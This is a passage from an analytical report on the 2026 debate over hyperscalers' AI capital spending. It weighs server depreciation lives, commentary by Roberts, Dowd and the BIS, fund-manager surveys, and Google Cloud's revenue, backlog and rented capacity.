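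According to Tully (2026), Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates thought the hardware could be worthless in as little as three years. In the firm's *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, Brightman argued that under plausible assumptions, more than half of the $650 billion in spending then expected for 2026 would replace hardware that was already economically obsolete, and only the rest would add capacity.

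Brightman's conclusion is reasonable for chips but too harsh for capex as a whole. If everything the five companies bought in 2025 and 2026 lost a third of its value each year, the loss in 2026 would be roughly $354 billion, or just over half of the $650 billion. But a data center's walls, cooling pipes and power lines don't lose a third of their value in a year. If only the servers aged that fast, and they made up 60% of the spending, the loss would be about a third of the $650 billion, plus some loss on purchases from 2024.

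Even so, a short server life would do more damage than the accounting suggests. A company that spends $100 billion a year on servers can keep $600 billion worth running if they last six years, but only $300 billion worth if they last three. Dubach adds in *AI Capex Arms Race* that falling prices for AI may attract more customers but also leave less time for expensive hardware to earn an adequate return.

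The best evidence for longer lives comes from what people pay to rent older chips. Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs, which found that rents for Nvidia's A100 and H100, released in 2020 and 2022, had stayed high enough to imply lives of five to six years. Owners can keep earning from aging chips by moving them from training the newest models to less demanding work, such as answering ordinary users' questions. Rents are better evidence than opinions about how fast technology moves because they are real prices. But these rents come from a period when computing was scarce, and an H100 in 2026 was at most about four years old, so none had yet reached its sixth year. Shaping Tomorrow also doubts that chips for training the most advanced models will stay useful for as long now that Nvidia releases better ones every year.

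Yardeni QuickTakes' *The debate about the quality of AI earnings* sided with the hyperscalers against Burry, noting that the United States had as many as 4,000 data centers in 2021 and that many still run on their original chips. This is weaker support because most of those data centers held ordinary processors for websites, storage and business software, and newer processors do not make older ones uneconomic for such work in the same way. A chip can also keep running long after it stops making much money.

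Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, found that lenders to CoreWeave, one of the neoclouds that borrow heavily to buy chips, had agreed to spread the cost of GPUs evenly over six years, with no allowance for resale value at the end. Lenders lose money if they get this wrong, so their agreement is some evidence that the schedule is reasonable. But Microsoft provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and lenders may have relied more on contracts like Microsoft's than on the chips. Cape Fear Advisors argues that owners rarely move a rack of servers once it is running, so its value depends on the price of an hour of computing when the first rental contract ends and the owner needs a second.

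When electricity is scarce, it can make sense to replace chips that are still making money. Suppose an old rack earns $40 an hour after electricity costs. A new rack that uses the same power would earn $120 an hour, and buying it costs $60 for each hour of its life. An owner with spare power would run both, but an owner without it would do better to replace the old rack, because the new one earns $60 an hour after its purchase cost, compared with $40 for the old one. Old chips therefore hold their value best when new chips are scarce and worst when power is scarce. If Dowd was right about the grid, some of the six-year lives may prove too long for that reason alone.

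The two sides may also be measuring different things, so Goldman's rents and Brightman's three years could both be roughly right. A chip can earn money for six years and still lose most of its value in three. For example, $100 billion of servers might earn $40 billion after running costs in the first year, then $30 billion, $20 billion, $12 billion, $8 billion and $5 billion. That is $115 billion in all, a profit of $15 billion. Depreciating the servers evenly, at $16.7 billion a year, would produce a profit of about $40 billion over the first three years and a loss of about $25 billion over the last three. At the halfway point, the servers would be on the books at $50 billion but have only $25 billion left to earn. The six-year life would be correct, but the early profits would still make the investment look better than it was.

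The investment newsletter UncoverAlpha also defended the hyperscalers in August 2026, arguing that they order chips, the largest and fastest-aging part of capex, only months before they need them and against demand they can already see. Amazon said that customers had reserved most of its 2027 capacity and "quite a bit" of 2028's. New chips would end up idle in huge numbers only if demand disappeared within a quarter or two. Ordering late is good protection against buying too many chips next year, but it does much less for the owner of chips already three years old, whose customers may prefer newer ones when their contracts run out.

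### What one year more or less does to profit

For servers that cost *C*, cutting the life from six years to five raises the yearly charge by

*C*/5 − *C*/6 = *C*/30

On $100 billion of servers, cutting the assumed useful life from six years to five adds $3.3 billion a year to depreciation. Going from five years to four adds another $5 billion, and from four to three another $8.3 billion. Extending the life from six years to seven lowers annual depreciation by only $2.4 billion.

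Rosenberg Research's *Fast Chips, Slow Books* estimated that changing the assumed life of servers by one year changes Big Tech's earnings by $2–3 billion. Shaping Tomorrow thought that applying Amazon's five-year life to the whole group would add tens of billions of dollars in depreciation. By the formula, a change of $2–3 billion corresponds to servers that cost $60–90 billion, about what a single large company might own, while a change of $20 billion corresponds to $600 billion of servers. The larger figure is closer to the right scale for five companies that together were spending more than $700 billion a year, most of it on chips.

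An extra $20 billion of cost is about 4% of the expected $506 billion net profit, before tax. Shareholders could tolerate that, and the dispute over one year is mostly about the quality of earnings. A cut from six years to three on the same $600 billion would add $100 billion a year, about a fifth of the expected profit. Shareholders would certainly notice that, and the dispute would then be about whether the business makes sense.

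Shortening the assumed life partway through reduces annual profit more sharply, because the company has to spread the remaining cost over fewer remaining years. After three years of a six-year life, servers that cost $100 billion have $50 billion left to depreciate. If the company then decides that they will last only four years in total, it has to charge the whole $50 billion in the next year, three times the planned $16.7 billion. Managers who wait for overwhelming evidence before shortening the life therefore risk a larger annual charge when they do.

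None of this changes how much cash companies have already spent, but it could change what they do next. Fidelity expected depreciation to grow by as much as 40% in the following year even on current useful lives, and argued that companies cut capex when their margins come under pressure, as Amazon had done three years before. This is the most direct link between Roberts's accounting argument and Dowd's conclusion. Cutting capex doesn't reduce depreciation on servers already bought, but it slows the growth of later charges and quickly restores free cash flow, so managers under pressure from shareholders would be tempted to do it. Alphabet's operating margin fell only slightly in the second quarter, but its depreciation had barely begun to catch up with its spending.

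### Why Roberts wanted to buy

Roberts did not tell people to sell, although the headline suggested he would. He thought investors were right that cash was draining away but wrong to conclude from this that the companies were in trouble. Negative free cash flow shows that a company is spending, but only the revenue that the new assets later bring in will show whether it spent wisely.

His main example was Amazon. Its free cash flow over the previous twelve months had fallen to $1.2 billion, from $25.9 billion a year earlier, because it was putting some $200 billion a year into data centers, chips and power. Amazon spends the cash at once, but the assets should earn money for years. He thought a fall in free cash flow was easier to defend when the cash went into investment than when it went into share buybacks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also noted that all five hyperscalers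 remained profitable, but it projected that their combined capex would overtake their operating cash flow between the second and fourth quarters of 2026.

Roberts supported this with the growth of the cloud businesses. Google Cloud had grown 82%, Microsoft's Azure was growing by nearly 40%, and growth at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had risen to 28%. Their backlogs, meaning contracted revenue not yet recognized, were $514 billion at Google, more than $600 billion at Microsoft and more than $360 billion at Amazon. Roberts took these figures as evidence that the companies could not build fast enough to meet demand.

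Roberts had good reason to say that spending is not the same as waste, but his appeal to the companies' record was weaker. He wrote that betting on a permanent loss of cash flow meant betting against "the best capital allocators of the past two decades". They earned that reputation mostly in software, advertising and online retail, and at least in the first two, they needed far less equipment for each dollar of sales than they do now. Bu had cited this shift toward equipment as a reason analysts could not forecast depreciation from the companies' past.

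Roberts also claimed that the market was "pricing the bill and ignoring the asset". Alphabet's market value had fallen by many times the $15 billion that it added to its 2026 capex guidance, so investors were reacting to more than one year's extra spending. Roberts saw such reactions as excessive, but the fall alone doesn't show whether investors were overreacting or judging the asset itself, by lowering their estimate of what several more years of heavy spending would earn.

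Roberts's advice was cautious. RIA Advisors kept its AI shares at target weight, a preset percentage of the portfolio that a manager maintains by selling some shares after a rally and buying more after a fall. The firm would not add to its position before the next week's results. After that, Roberts wanted to buy when prices fell, "in pieces rather than all at once", choosing companies whose cloud growth and backlog clearly justified the spending. The Friday article had told investors to trim shares that had risen sharply, hedge, and hold cash in case of disappointments. The two sets of advice are consistent if the cash from trimming pays for the later purchases.

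Buying in stages made sense for someone who expected prices to fall further, and Roberts said more losses over the next quarter or two would not surprise him. Shares were expensive, capex guidance kept rising, and the S&P 500 had closed the week at 7,412, below its average of the previous 50 trading days. He cared most about the 200-day average, at 7,001, and said a fall below it would "change the conversation". Unlike Dowd, he therefore gave a level at which he would become more defensive, but it was based on the market's direction, not on depreciation or cloud revenue.

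### The tests for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Three of the five biggest spenders would report in the following week, not four as Roberts wrote. His fourth company was Apple, which he included as a contrast because its capex was small next to the cash it brought in. For the other three, he named the result that would justify the spending.

| Company | Report due | Capex planned for 2026, as Roberts gave it | What he wanted to see |
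|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 29 July | About $190 billion | Azure growing 39–40%, as management had forecast |
| Meta | 29 July | $125–145 billion | A visible lift to advertising revenue from AI |
| Amazon | 30 July | About $200 billion | AWS growth holding near 28% |

In the latest quarter, Microsoft had spent $31.9 billion on capex and had $15.8 billion of free cash flow left, so its operations had produced $47.7 billion in cash. Capex of $190 billion a year would use up nearly all of that, at an average of $47.5 billion a quarter. The comparison is rough because Microsoft leases some of its equipment, and only some totals for its capex include those leases. Roberts thought the spending would look justified if Azure met its forecast, but that "the cash-flow math gets uncomfortable in a hurry" if it missed.

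A miss in Azure's growth would have been hard to interpret, though, because Microsoft reportedly already had more orders than it could fill. Growth could fall short because Microsoft lacked data centers, which would call for more capex, or because demand was weak, which would call for less. A miss at Amazon would have been hard to interpret for the same reason, although Roberts considered AWS growth the best single sign of whether the company's spending was turning into revenue.

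Growth rates also don't show how much a company spent to grow. A cloud business with $100 billion of revenue that grows 40% adds $40 billion. If it needed $60 billion of new servers to do that, depreciation over six years would be $10 billion a year, and the expansion would probably be profitable. If it needed $240 billion of servers, depreciation would take all $40 billion of the new revenue and leave nothing for electricity or staff. The business would pass Roberts's test in either case. A better test would compare the added revenue, after running costs, with the capital that produced it, but companies rarely publish enough to calculate that for AI alone.

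Meta was the hardest case, and Roberts's firm did not own its shares. Meta was spending almost as heavily as the others but had no cloud business to sell computing to outsiders, so AI had to pay for itself mainly through better-targeted advertising and more time spent on its apps. Roberts expected that Meta's free cash flow could turn negative if capex kept climbing, and he thought it had the least protection of the group if the spending failed. He called Meta the purest test, but it was the only one of the three for which he gave no number. Advertising revenue can rise because AI has improved the ads or because advertisers have bigger budgets that year, and he did not explain how an investor would tell which was the cause.

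## Other warnings of July 2026 and how the commentary was received

Central bankers and fund managers were already worried about AI spending when Alphabet reported its results. The most authoritative warning came from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks and monitors the financial system.

### The warning from the Bank for International Settlements

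The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* came out on 28 June, more than three weeks before Alphabet's results. The BIS expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined. It wrote that these commitments were "outpacing earnings and the free cash flow of these firms", and that some were borrowing as a result.

The comparison with earnings is sound, because Roberts's capex figure for 2026 was far higher than the profit analysts expected from the five companies. The comparison with free cash flow is loosely worded, because free cash flow already subtracts capex. It would have been clearer to say that capex was using up nearly all of the companies' operating cash flow.

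The BIS also explained why well-run companies might overspend, which Dowd and Roberts had not done. If managers believe that only a few companies will dominate AI, each has a reason to outspend the others. Suppose five companies compete for a market that will be worth $100 billion to the winner. If each spends $10 billion, the industry gains $50 billion overall. If each then raises its spending to $25 billion to improve its odds, nobody's odds change and the industry loses $25 billion.

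The BIS built a model of such a contest. In the model, the industry's surplus (revenue minus capex and debt payments) shrinks as capex rises, and it can turn negative if AI's productivity falls 50% short and lenders withdraw some of their money. The result depends heavily on those assumptions, so it illustrates a danger without showing how likely it is. But it weakens Roberts's appeal to the hyperscalers' record, because five companies that allocate capital well can still lose money together if they are all competing for the same prize.

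The BIS thought that if returns disappointed, "a sudden pullback in financing" could turn the boom into a long slump in investment. The hyperscalers would cut capex, and the contractors that build data centers, whose finances are much weaker than the hyperscalers', would lose revenue they needed to repay their debts. Share prices would fall, and lenders would become more cautious about companies in general.

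Dowd made a similar argument but put the events in a different order. He thought private credit had already stalled and would drag down capex. The BIS also saw stress in private credit, where some funds for ordinary investors faced growing withdrawal requests. But it expected a wider credit crunch only after a larger shock, such as a jump in inflation or a sharp fall in AI shares. It also estimated that AI and information technology together made up about 15% of the portfolios of direct lending funds, the main lenders in private credit. That share had grown fast, but most of these funds' lending was still outside AI. The BIS's findings therefore support Dowd's view of the danger much better than his claim that the boom had already begun to end.

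The BIS argued that shortages of electricity, chips and grid equipment could make overinvestment worse, because companies sign long contracts to secure supply and remain bound by them if demand is lower than expected. Yardeni, by contrast, had called limits on power and money healthy for the boom. Both effects are possible, since a shortage limits how much a company can build this year, while the contracts it signs in response may force it to buy too much three years later.

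The BIS compared the AI boom with the canal mania of the 1830s, Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s. In each case a real breakthrough attracted more money than it could repay, and the reversal brought a recession. The comparison shows that a technology can succeed while its investors lose money, but it is weaker as a forecast because it leaves out investment booms that ended without a recession.

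Fortune (2026) made the comparison sound more like a prediction. The BIS had written that the earlier booms ended in recessions, and then that the AI boom resembled them, "highlighting potential downside risks in the near term". Fortune quoted the two sentences in reverse order and left off those last words, so the statement about recessions came immediately after the one about the resemblance. AI was also only one of the BIS's four main concerns, alongside inflation, weak public finances and a fragile financial system. The opening summary of the BIS (2026) press release mentioned finance, public debt and supply shocks, but not AI.

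Whether an AI bust would cause a recession depends partly on how much the spending adds to the economy. The BIS cited estimates that AI investment contributed about one percentage point to American growth in 2025. Goldman Sachs put the effect on measured growth in 2026 at only 0.1 points, according to Benzinga's *Why Fund Managers Now Fear AI Capex More Than Iran* (2026). The two figures cover different years, and imports may explain some of the gap, since money spent on foreign chips adds little to American output. If Goldman is closer, lower AI investment alone would hardly cause an American recession. Most of the harm would then come through share prices and credit, both of which worried the BIS. American households held more of their wealth in shares than before the dot-com crash.

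### The sentence Dowd attributed to the BIS

Dowd cited the BIS to support his argument, calling it the "Bank of International Settlements". He put in quotation marks a sentence that begins "AI has boosted confidence via productivity expectations" and ends with a warning about "overinvestment boom-bust cycles we've seen before".

That sentence does not appear in the BIS report's discussion of AI. The BIS did make each of its points, about the hoped-for productivity, the threat to jobs, the supply bottlenecks and the history of booms and busts, but spread them over several pages and wrote in a much stiffer style, without contractions such as "we've". Dowd may have quoted someone's summary of the report, or summarized it himself and added quotation marks.

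The actual BIS text would have supported Dowd's argument better than the sentence he mistakenly used. His whole case rests on credit, and the BIS had written of a sudden loss of financing, but his sentence contains nothing about lenders. A week before Alphabet's results, West Coast Stat Views' blog post *As previously mentioned, sometimes it's less about the facts* (2026) quoted the report's passages on financing and debt accurately, and remarked that followers of skeptics such as the writer Ed Zitron had heard it all before in livelier language. The blogger also acknowledged that the BIS was cautiously optimistic about AI in the long run, which Dowd did not mention.

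### What fund managers feared and what they owned

Bank of America surveys professional fund managers every month about their expectations and holdings. It ran the July survey from the 2nd to the 9th. Masoni (2026) reported for Reuters that 45% of respondents named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, meaning an unlikely event that would do great damage. It was the most common answer. In June the figure was 28%, according to Benzinga's *Optimism on the Economy Is at a Record* (2026).

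The managers were also asked where a systemic credit event, a crisis that spreads through the lending system, would most likely begin. Capital spending by hyperscalers came first with 48%, ahead of private credit, which Dowd treated as the weak point, with 34%.

Yet they had hardly acted on these fears. They had trimmed their technology holdings but still owned more than their benchmarks called for, and Masoni reported that none were betting on a fall in the sector. Only 28% expected a hyperscaler to cut its capex during 2026, while 61% did not. Baxter (2026) reported in *Revealed*, for the British investment platform Interactive Investor, that 48% thought AI shares were not in a bubble and 43% thought they were.

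Benzinga called this a contradiction, because nobody was selling "the trade they fear most", but managers can name a risk as the greatest they face without expecting it to happen soon. They were still exposed if they turned out to be wrong. They held only 3.6% of their portfolios in cash, so they had little money ready to buy shares after a fall. Bank of America treats cash that low as a signal to sell, and its report appeared nine days before the sell-off of 23 July.

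Investors had complained about overspending since at least the winter. In the February survey, about 35% said that companies were investing too much, the highest share in two decades of data, according to Bloomberg's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026). The four biggest technology companies were then planning to spend about $650 billion in 2026. Despite the complaints, analysts expected by late July that the companies would spend about 11% more than that.

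### Skeptics with other arguments

Ott (2026), in *Andvari's Q2 2026 Letter*, made the most careful case against AI shares that month. Douglas Ott, who invests for clients at the firm Andvari, wrote on 14 July that the boom was near the top of its "capital cycle". The idea comes from Marathon Asset Management, a British investment firm, and concentrates on supply:

1. An industry earns high profits, often because customers want more than it can produce.
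2. The profits attract new competitors, and existing companies expand.
3. The new capacity takes time to build, so profits stay high and investors keep putting in money.
4. The capacity arrives, too many sellers compete for the same customers, and profits fall.
5. Weak companies fail or stop investing, and the survivors recover.

Strong demand is therefore not reassuring, because it starts the cycle. Ott reported that Nvidia's best chips were booked up for 12 months and that some makers of power turbines would not deliver until 2030. He saw such shortages as a reason to expect overbuilding later. Roberts, by contrast, took the hyperscalers' large backlogs as evidence that the spending was justified.

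Ott's main example was the American railroads, which transformed the country without making their shareholders unusually rich. Railroad shares returned about 8.3% a year including dividends over nearly two centuries, which Ott considered roughly the market average. Many lenders lost heavily, with about half of all outstanding railroad bonds defaulting between 1873 and 1879. Companies that owned at least a quarter of the country's track failed between 1893 and 1897.

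Ott admitted that the theory cannot predict when new capacity will catch up with demand, and that high profits and heavy investment can last for years before it does. He cited a December 2025 estimate by the fund company Vanguard that the investment phase might have one to three years left. He also admitted that holding few AI shares had hurt his clients' returns "over the last several years". He had still bought Amazon and Microsoft shares in 2026, because both companies have large businesses that do not depend on AI. He and Roberts disagreed about the boom, but both owned businesses that could survive a mistake.

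The newsletter Offside Research focused on the quality of profits, claiming in the week of the sell-off that over half of the earnings per share at Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia came from unrealized gains on stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The proportion was right for Alphabet's second quarter, but the explanation was partly wrong, because SpaceX, not OpenAI, was one of the two main sources of the gains. Amazon had not yet reported its second quarter, so the claim about Amazon could rest only on earlier results.

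Offside Research argued that price wars over AI models would wipe out these gains. Falling prices could reduce the value of Alphabet's stake in Anthropic, and that loss would count against its profit. They would not directly affect the SpaceX shares or Alphabet's operating profit. The newsletter also wrongly compared depreciation to a tax bill that falls due all at once after several years, when companies actually pay for servers near the start of that period. It then invited readers to subscribe to learn which investments would win whether AI succeeded or failed.

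The economist Paul Krugman was more concerned with who would profit from AI. He argued in *When the Chips Are Down* that the capital spending made sense only if AI brought large economic gains and the companies that moved first kept a large share of them. Chinese developers threatened the second condition with cheaper models that were almost as good. This is a more careful version of Dowd's point about Kimi K3, because it allows that AI could greatly benefit its users and still be a poor investment for the companies building it.

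The threat is more direct for companies that sell models than for those that rent out computing. A customer who switches from an American model to a Chinese open-weight one may still run it in Amazon's data centers. But Krugman noted that the Chinese models need much less computing, so data center owners would lose business too unless lower prices led customers to use much more AI.

By the end of the month, some observers thought shareholders would force a change. On 29 July, hours before Microsoft and Meta reported earnings, Interactive Brokers published *AI Capex Hits a Tipping Point as Investors Demand More Corporate Discipline* (2026), in which Christine Short of the data firm Wall Street Horizon argued that investors had begun to punish heavy spenders. Shares in companies that raised their capex fell even when profits were good. Apple, which spent less than the other tech giants, had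 just overtaken Nvidia as the world's most valuable company. Short thought the hyperscalers might change course without fully reversing, and said even slower growth in spending would be big news.

One of Short's main pieces of evidence was that companies had announced more than 100 sales of additional shares in the second quarter, the most in five years. That count came from a database of over 11,000 companies worldwide, so five hyperscalers can have made up only a small part of it. Short acknowledged that rising interest rates were also putting pressure on smaller companies. Apple's new rank is weak evidence too, because Apple overtook Nvidia while chip shares were falling. The reaction to Alphabet's results supports the claim about investors better than the share sales or Apple's rank. But Short wrote that forecasts still pointed to higher capex in the coming quarters, so any new discipline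 had yet to show up in spending.

### How ZeroHedge presented the two articles

ZeroHedge has been online since 2009 and favors gloomy forecasts about markets and the economy. Its writers share the pen name Tyler Durden, from the novel and film *Fight Club*. The site also republishes articles by outsiders, usually under the same byline, with a line at the top naming the real author. Readers who see only the headline and byline can easily mistake an outsider's opinion for ZeroHedge's own. The editors choose which articles to republish and often write new headlines, which gives them some influence over how readers understand a piece even if they don't change its text.

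Dowd had called his post "Wall Street's AI Capex Party…It's 2 AM & The Bar Is About to Close!" ZeroHedge's headline, "'Caution Is Warranted': Ed Dowd Warns Wall Street's AI CapEx Party Is Ending", drops the joke, adds his name and quotes a mild phrase from his closing lines. Both headlines go further than Dowd's text. ZeroHedge's sounds more sober than his but makes a slightly stronger claim, because "is ending" implies that the end has already begun, not that it is about to.

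ZeroHedge republished Roberts's article a day after it appeared in the Real Investment Advice newsletter. The copy kept his headline but left out his opening market summary, which included some reassuring news. Eight of the eleven S&P 500 sectors had risen over the week, according to the summary, and the average share had held up well while shares of the largest companies fell.

Roberts's advice to buy in stages came near the end of the main essay, after long passages on vanishing cash and deferred costs, so removing the market summary did not remove it. Readers who looked only at the headline and first few paragraphs would still have thought Roberts was bearish. Those who read the essay without the preceding market notes would have missed two important qualifications: his firm's decision to wait for the next week's results, and the index level at which he would turn more cautious.

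### Replies, copies and comments

Nobody appears to have published a substantial reply naming either Dowd or Roberts. The responses that can be traced directly to the articles are copies, summaries and a few readers' comments.

TheNote's *'Caution Is Warranted'* is an unsigned summary of the ZeroHedge version of Dowd's article. Dowd's name appears in the title but not in the text, which presents stalled credit and weakening demand as facts rather than as his claims. It also leaves out his remark that the party would not end tomorrow. The summary adds no evidence, so anyone who read the argument on Substack, ZeroHedge and TheNote was reading Dowd's opinion each time.

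Only two readers commented on Dowd's original post, too few to show what Dowd's audience thought, and neither disputed it. One reported losing power for four days around the Fourth of July and took this as a sign that rolling blackouts had already begun. Utilities impose rolling blackouts on one area after another, usually for a few hours at a time, to keep demand within supply. A four-day outage in one part of a town is more likely to come from damaged equipment, and the reader gave no evidence linking it to data centers. The other reader wrote about China's ability to benefit from American know-how.

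The wider debate about AI spending was much livelier. ZeroHedge also ran pieces on the hyperscalers' hidden liabilities, and Goldman Sachs was studying AI debt. On 3 August Roberts's firm answered the bears in Advisor Perspectives' *AI Bear Case* (2026), which addressed complaints that Dowd shared, including the circular deals in which AI companies invest in their own customers. This debate was under way before Dowd's or Roberts's article appeared.

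The articles also did not cause the fall in technology shares. The sell-off of 23 July came before ZeroHedge republished either of them, and chip shares had been falling for weeks. Before Alphabet's results, Benzinga noted that a large fund of chip shares was already down more than 20% from its June peak.

Fund managers became less worried after the articles circulated. When Bank of America repeated its survey between 7 and 13 August, 32% named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, down from 45%, Trustnet reported. The share who expected no hyperscaler to cut its capex that year rose from 61% to 71%. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had reported their results between the two surveys, which probably influenced professional investors far more than anything published on ZeroHedge.

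## The case for continuing to spend

Alphabet's executives defended the spending on the call where they raised the 2026 guidance. They argued that customers wanted more computing than Alphabet could supply, so new data centers would bring in more revenue at a good profit. Most of their evidence came from Google Cloud.

### Google Cloud's growth and profit

Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% in the second quarter, to $24.8 billion, and its operating profit more than tripled. The first three rows of the table come from Alphabet's July filing, and the last comes from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

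| Quarter | Revenue ($bn) | Growth on a year earlier | Operating profit ($bn) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 13.6 | – | 2.8 | 20.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 20.0 | 63% | 6.6 | 32.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 24.8 | 82% | 8.8 | 35.6% |
| Q3 2026 | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 | 36.2% |

Second-quarter revenue was $11.1 billion higher than a year earlier and operating profit was $6.0 billion higher, so Alphabet kept about 54 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as operating profit. This is better evidence than the growth rates Roberts had asked for, because operating profit accounts for depreciation on servers already in use.

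Google Cloud's 35.6% margin leaves out future depreciation on equipment that Alphabet had not yet switched on. It also leaves out most of the cost of researching Gemini, Alphabet's family of AI models, because the company books that cost centrally. Those central activities lost $5.8 billion in the quarter, up from $3.4 billion. Charging the whole loss to Google Cloud would cut its margin to about 12%, but would overstate its share, because Google's search engine uses the same models. With the same charge, the margin a year earlier was about −4%, so it improved just as much with the central losses included.

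Some of Google Cloud's growth came from sales of TPU systems, which Alphabet first delivered to customers' own data centers in the second quarter. Alphabet receives most of the revenue from a system it sells once, rather than every month as it does when it rents one out. Ashkenazi, the finance chief, said on Alphabet's call that growth had "accelerated meaningfully" even without these sales, but she didn't say how large they were. Growth at the first quarter's rate of 63% would have produced $22.3 billion in revenue, so the sales cannot have exceeded about $2.5 billion. They will distort growth more in 2027, when Alphabet expects to record most of the revenue from the deals it has signed. Google Cloud's figures also include Wiz, a security company that Alphabet bought in March for $29.5 billion.

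Morningstar's *Alphabet earnings* argued that returns on AI were appearing across Alphabet's main businesses, including search, where revenue had grown 17%. That part of the case weakened in the autumn. Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, and growth in ad clicks slowed from 13% in the second quarter to 8% in the third, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Yet Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. AI may well make people search more without making them click on more ads.

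### Why Alphabet rented computers from SpaceX

Ashkenazi told investors that demand had outpaced Alphabet's capacity for several quarters, even though the company had added a great deal of capacity over three years. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, the published text of his opening remarks, that existing cloud customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%. Developers and companies were putting about 22 billion tokens a minute through Alphabet's models, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Tokens are the small units of text used to measure AI use. Token counts do not measure what customers pay, and Pichai said that much of the demand was for Alphabet's cheaper models. Token use rose 38% in three months, while Google Cloud's revenue rose 24%.

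Alphabet's decision to rent computing from another company is stronger evidence of a shortage. The Next Web noted that by some estimates Google owned more AI computing than any other company. In June, Google still agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX for $920 million a month. The contract runs through June 2029 and would cost a total of roughly $30 billion, according to AFP's *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* (2026). A Google Cloud spokesperson told AFP that this was "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, a service companies use to build AI agents, because demand had been even higher than expected.

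Alphabet had committed to much less than $30 billion, because either it or SpaceX can end their agreement on 90 days' notice after 31 December. Alphabet's filing lists a short-term lease, signed in June and starting in the third quarter, with a fixed cost of about $5.8 billion. The filing does not name the other party, but the sum is close to what Alphabet would owe SpaceX if it gave notice as soon as it could.

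Ashkenazi warned that rented capacity would put modest pressure on margins, and Pichai explained why Alphabet would accept that. In a hypothetical case, a customer offers $100 million a month for five years, starting now, but Alphabet's own data center will not open for six months. Rented machines cost $120 million a month, so Alphabet loses $20 million a month until the center opens, or $120 million in total. Its own machines then cost $65 million a month, so it earns $35 million a month for the remaining 54 months, or $1.89 billion. Turning the customer away would avoid the loss but give up the profit. That profit could shrink or disappear if the data center opens late or the customer leaves early. If the customer would have waited for the data center anyway, Alphabet could have avoided the $120 million loss without losing the customer.

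Google Cloud's margin rose slightly in the third quarter, so the warning about margins proved too cautious, at least at first. But Alphabet kept only about 39 cents of each dollar of revenue added since the second quarter, compared with 47 cents the quarter before. Alphabet also paid a reduced fee under the SpaceX deal while the capacity ramped up through September, so the deal's full cost was still to come.

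The shortage was partly Alphabet's own choice. Pichai said the company first sets aside the computing it needs to develop the most advanced models, then divides the rest among search, YouTube and cloud customers. Alphabet could have rented out more machines if it had trained less ambitious models. Some of its capital spending is therefore meant to keep up with rivals, the motive the BIS thought could lead well-run companies to overspend.

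### How management answered the question about returns

Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked Pichai how his view of the return on AI investment and its timing had changed in a year. He asked Ashkenazi what limits she was putting on spending for 2027.

Pichai replied that AI was at a very early stage among both consumers and businesses. He said that many of the chief executives he talked to had barely started using it, and that Alphabet had become "more bullish" over the past year. Ashkenazi said that Alphabet looked several years ahead and would keep investing "as long as we see an attractive return". Neither gave a rate of return, a date or a ceiling on spending.

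Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo then asked whether computing capacity bought in 2027 would earn less than earlier purchases because suppliers were raising prices. Pichai said that Alphabet could raise its own prices to reflect higher costs, and that demand from customers renewing long-term deals was exceptional. That is a reasonable answer during a shortage, when customers are waiting for capacity, but a company will find it much harder to pass on its costs once its competitors have idle machines.

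Outsiders could make only a crude estimate of the return. Google Cloud's extra operating profit was running at about $24 billion a year, and Alphabet had spent $132 billion on capex in the twelve months to June. That is a return of 18% before tax, or about 11% after subtracting the growth in central costs, which are mostly AI research. These figures could be too low, because some of the $132 billion went to search or to data centers that had not opened, or too high, because most of the depreciation on the new equipment was still to come. The spending was not obviously wasteful, but outsiders could not tell whether the return was attractive.

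Growth in cloud revenue did not relieve the strain on cash either, because a company short of capacity has to build more to grow. In the quarter when Alphabet's cloud revenue doubled, its capex reached a record $51.4 billion and its free cash flow fell to −$9.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

### How much the backlog guarantees

Google Cloud's backlog was $514 billion at the end of June, up from Morningstar's figure of $108 billion a year earlier. Alphabet began counting contracts of a year or less during that time, but these can account for only a small part of the increase because Google Cloud's revenue is about $100 billion a year.

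Alphabet expected to recognize just over half of the backlog as revenue within 24 months. That comes to a little over $257 billion, or about $32 billion a quarter on average. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had already reached $30.7 billion by the third quarter. The contracts signed by June were therefore enough to hold revenue near its new level, but doubling it again would require new contracts or customers who kept using more than they had promised to.

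The backlog excludes contracts that customers can cancel, but a customer could still run out of money. Anthropic accounted for more than 40% of the backlog that Google disclosed in April, according to Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026), which cited The Information. Alphabet acknowledges in its July filing that if the other parties to its largest contracts fail to meet their obligations, it might go unpaid and be left with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

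Alphabet also had $811 billion of its own purchase commitments and other contractual obligations at the end of June, mainly for technical infrastructure and inventory. Rijo found $1.08 trillion of commitments in the next quarter's filing, though the two totals may not cover the same items. Much of this equipment was for search and Alphabet's own research, so the commitments need not match the backlog. But if a large customer defaulted, Alphabet would lose the revenue and still have to pay for the machines it had ordered.

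### Roberts's reply to the bears

Investors who favored the spending relied on much the same evidence. Brian Therien, an analyst at the brokerage Edward Jones, saw Alphabet's higher guidance as a sign that the build-out would last, though he thought shareholders were paying more attention to returns, according to Fox Business' *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears*.

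Roberts, who in July had advised buying AI shares in stages, went further in his 3 August article in Advisor Perspectives. He divided the bears' case into three claims: that the profits are fake, that the demand is manufactured, and that the spending will never earn a return. He thought the first two were half right and the third wrong.

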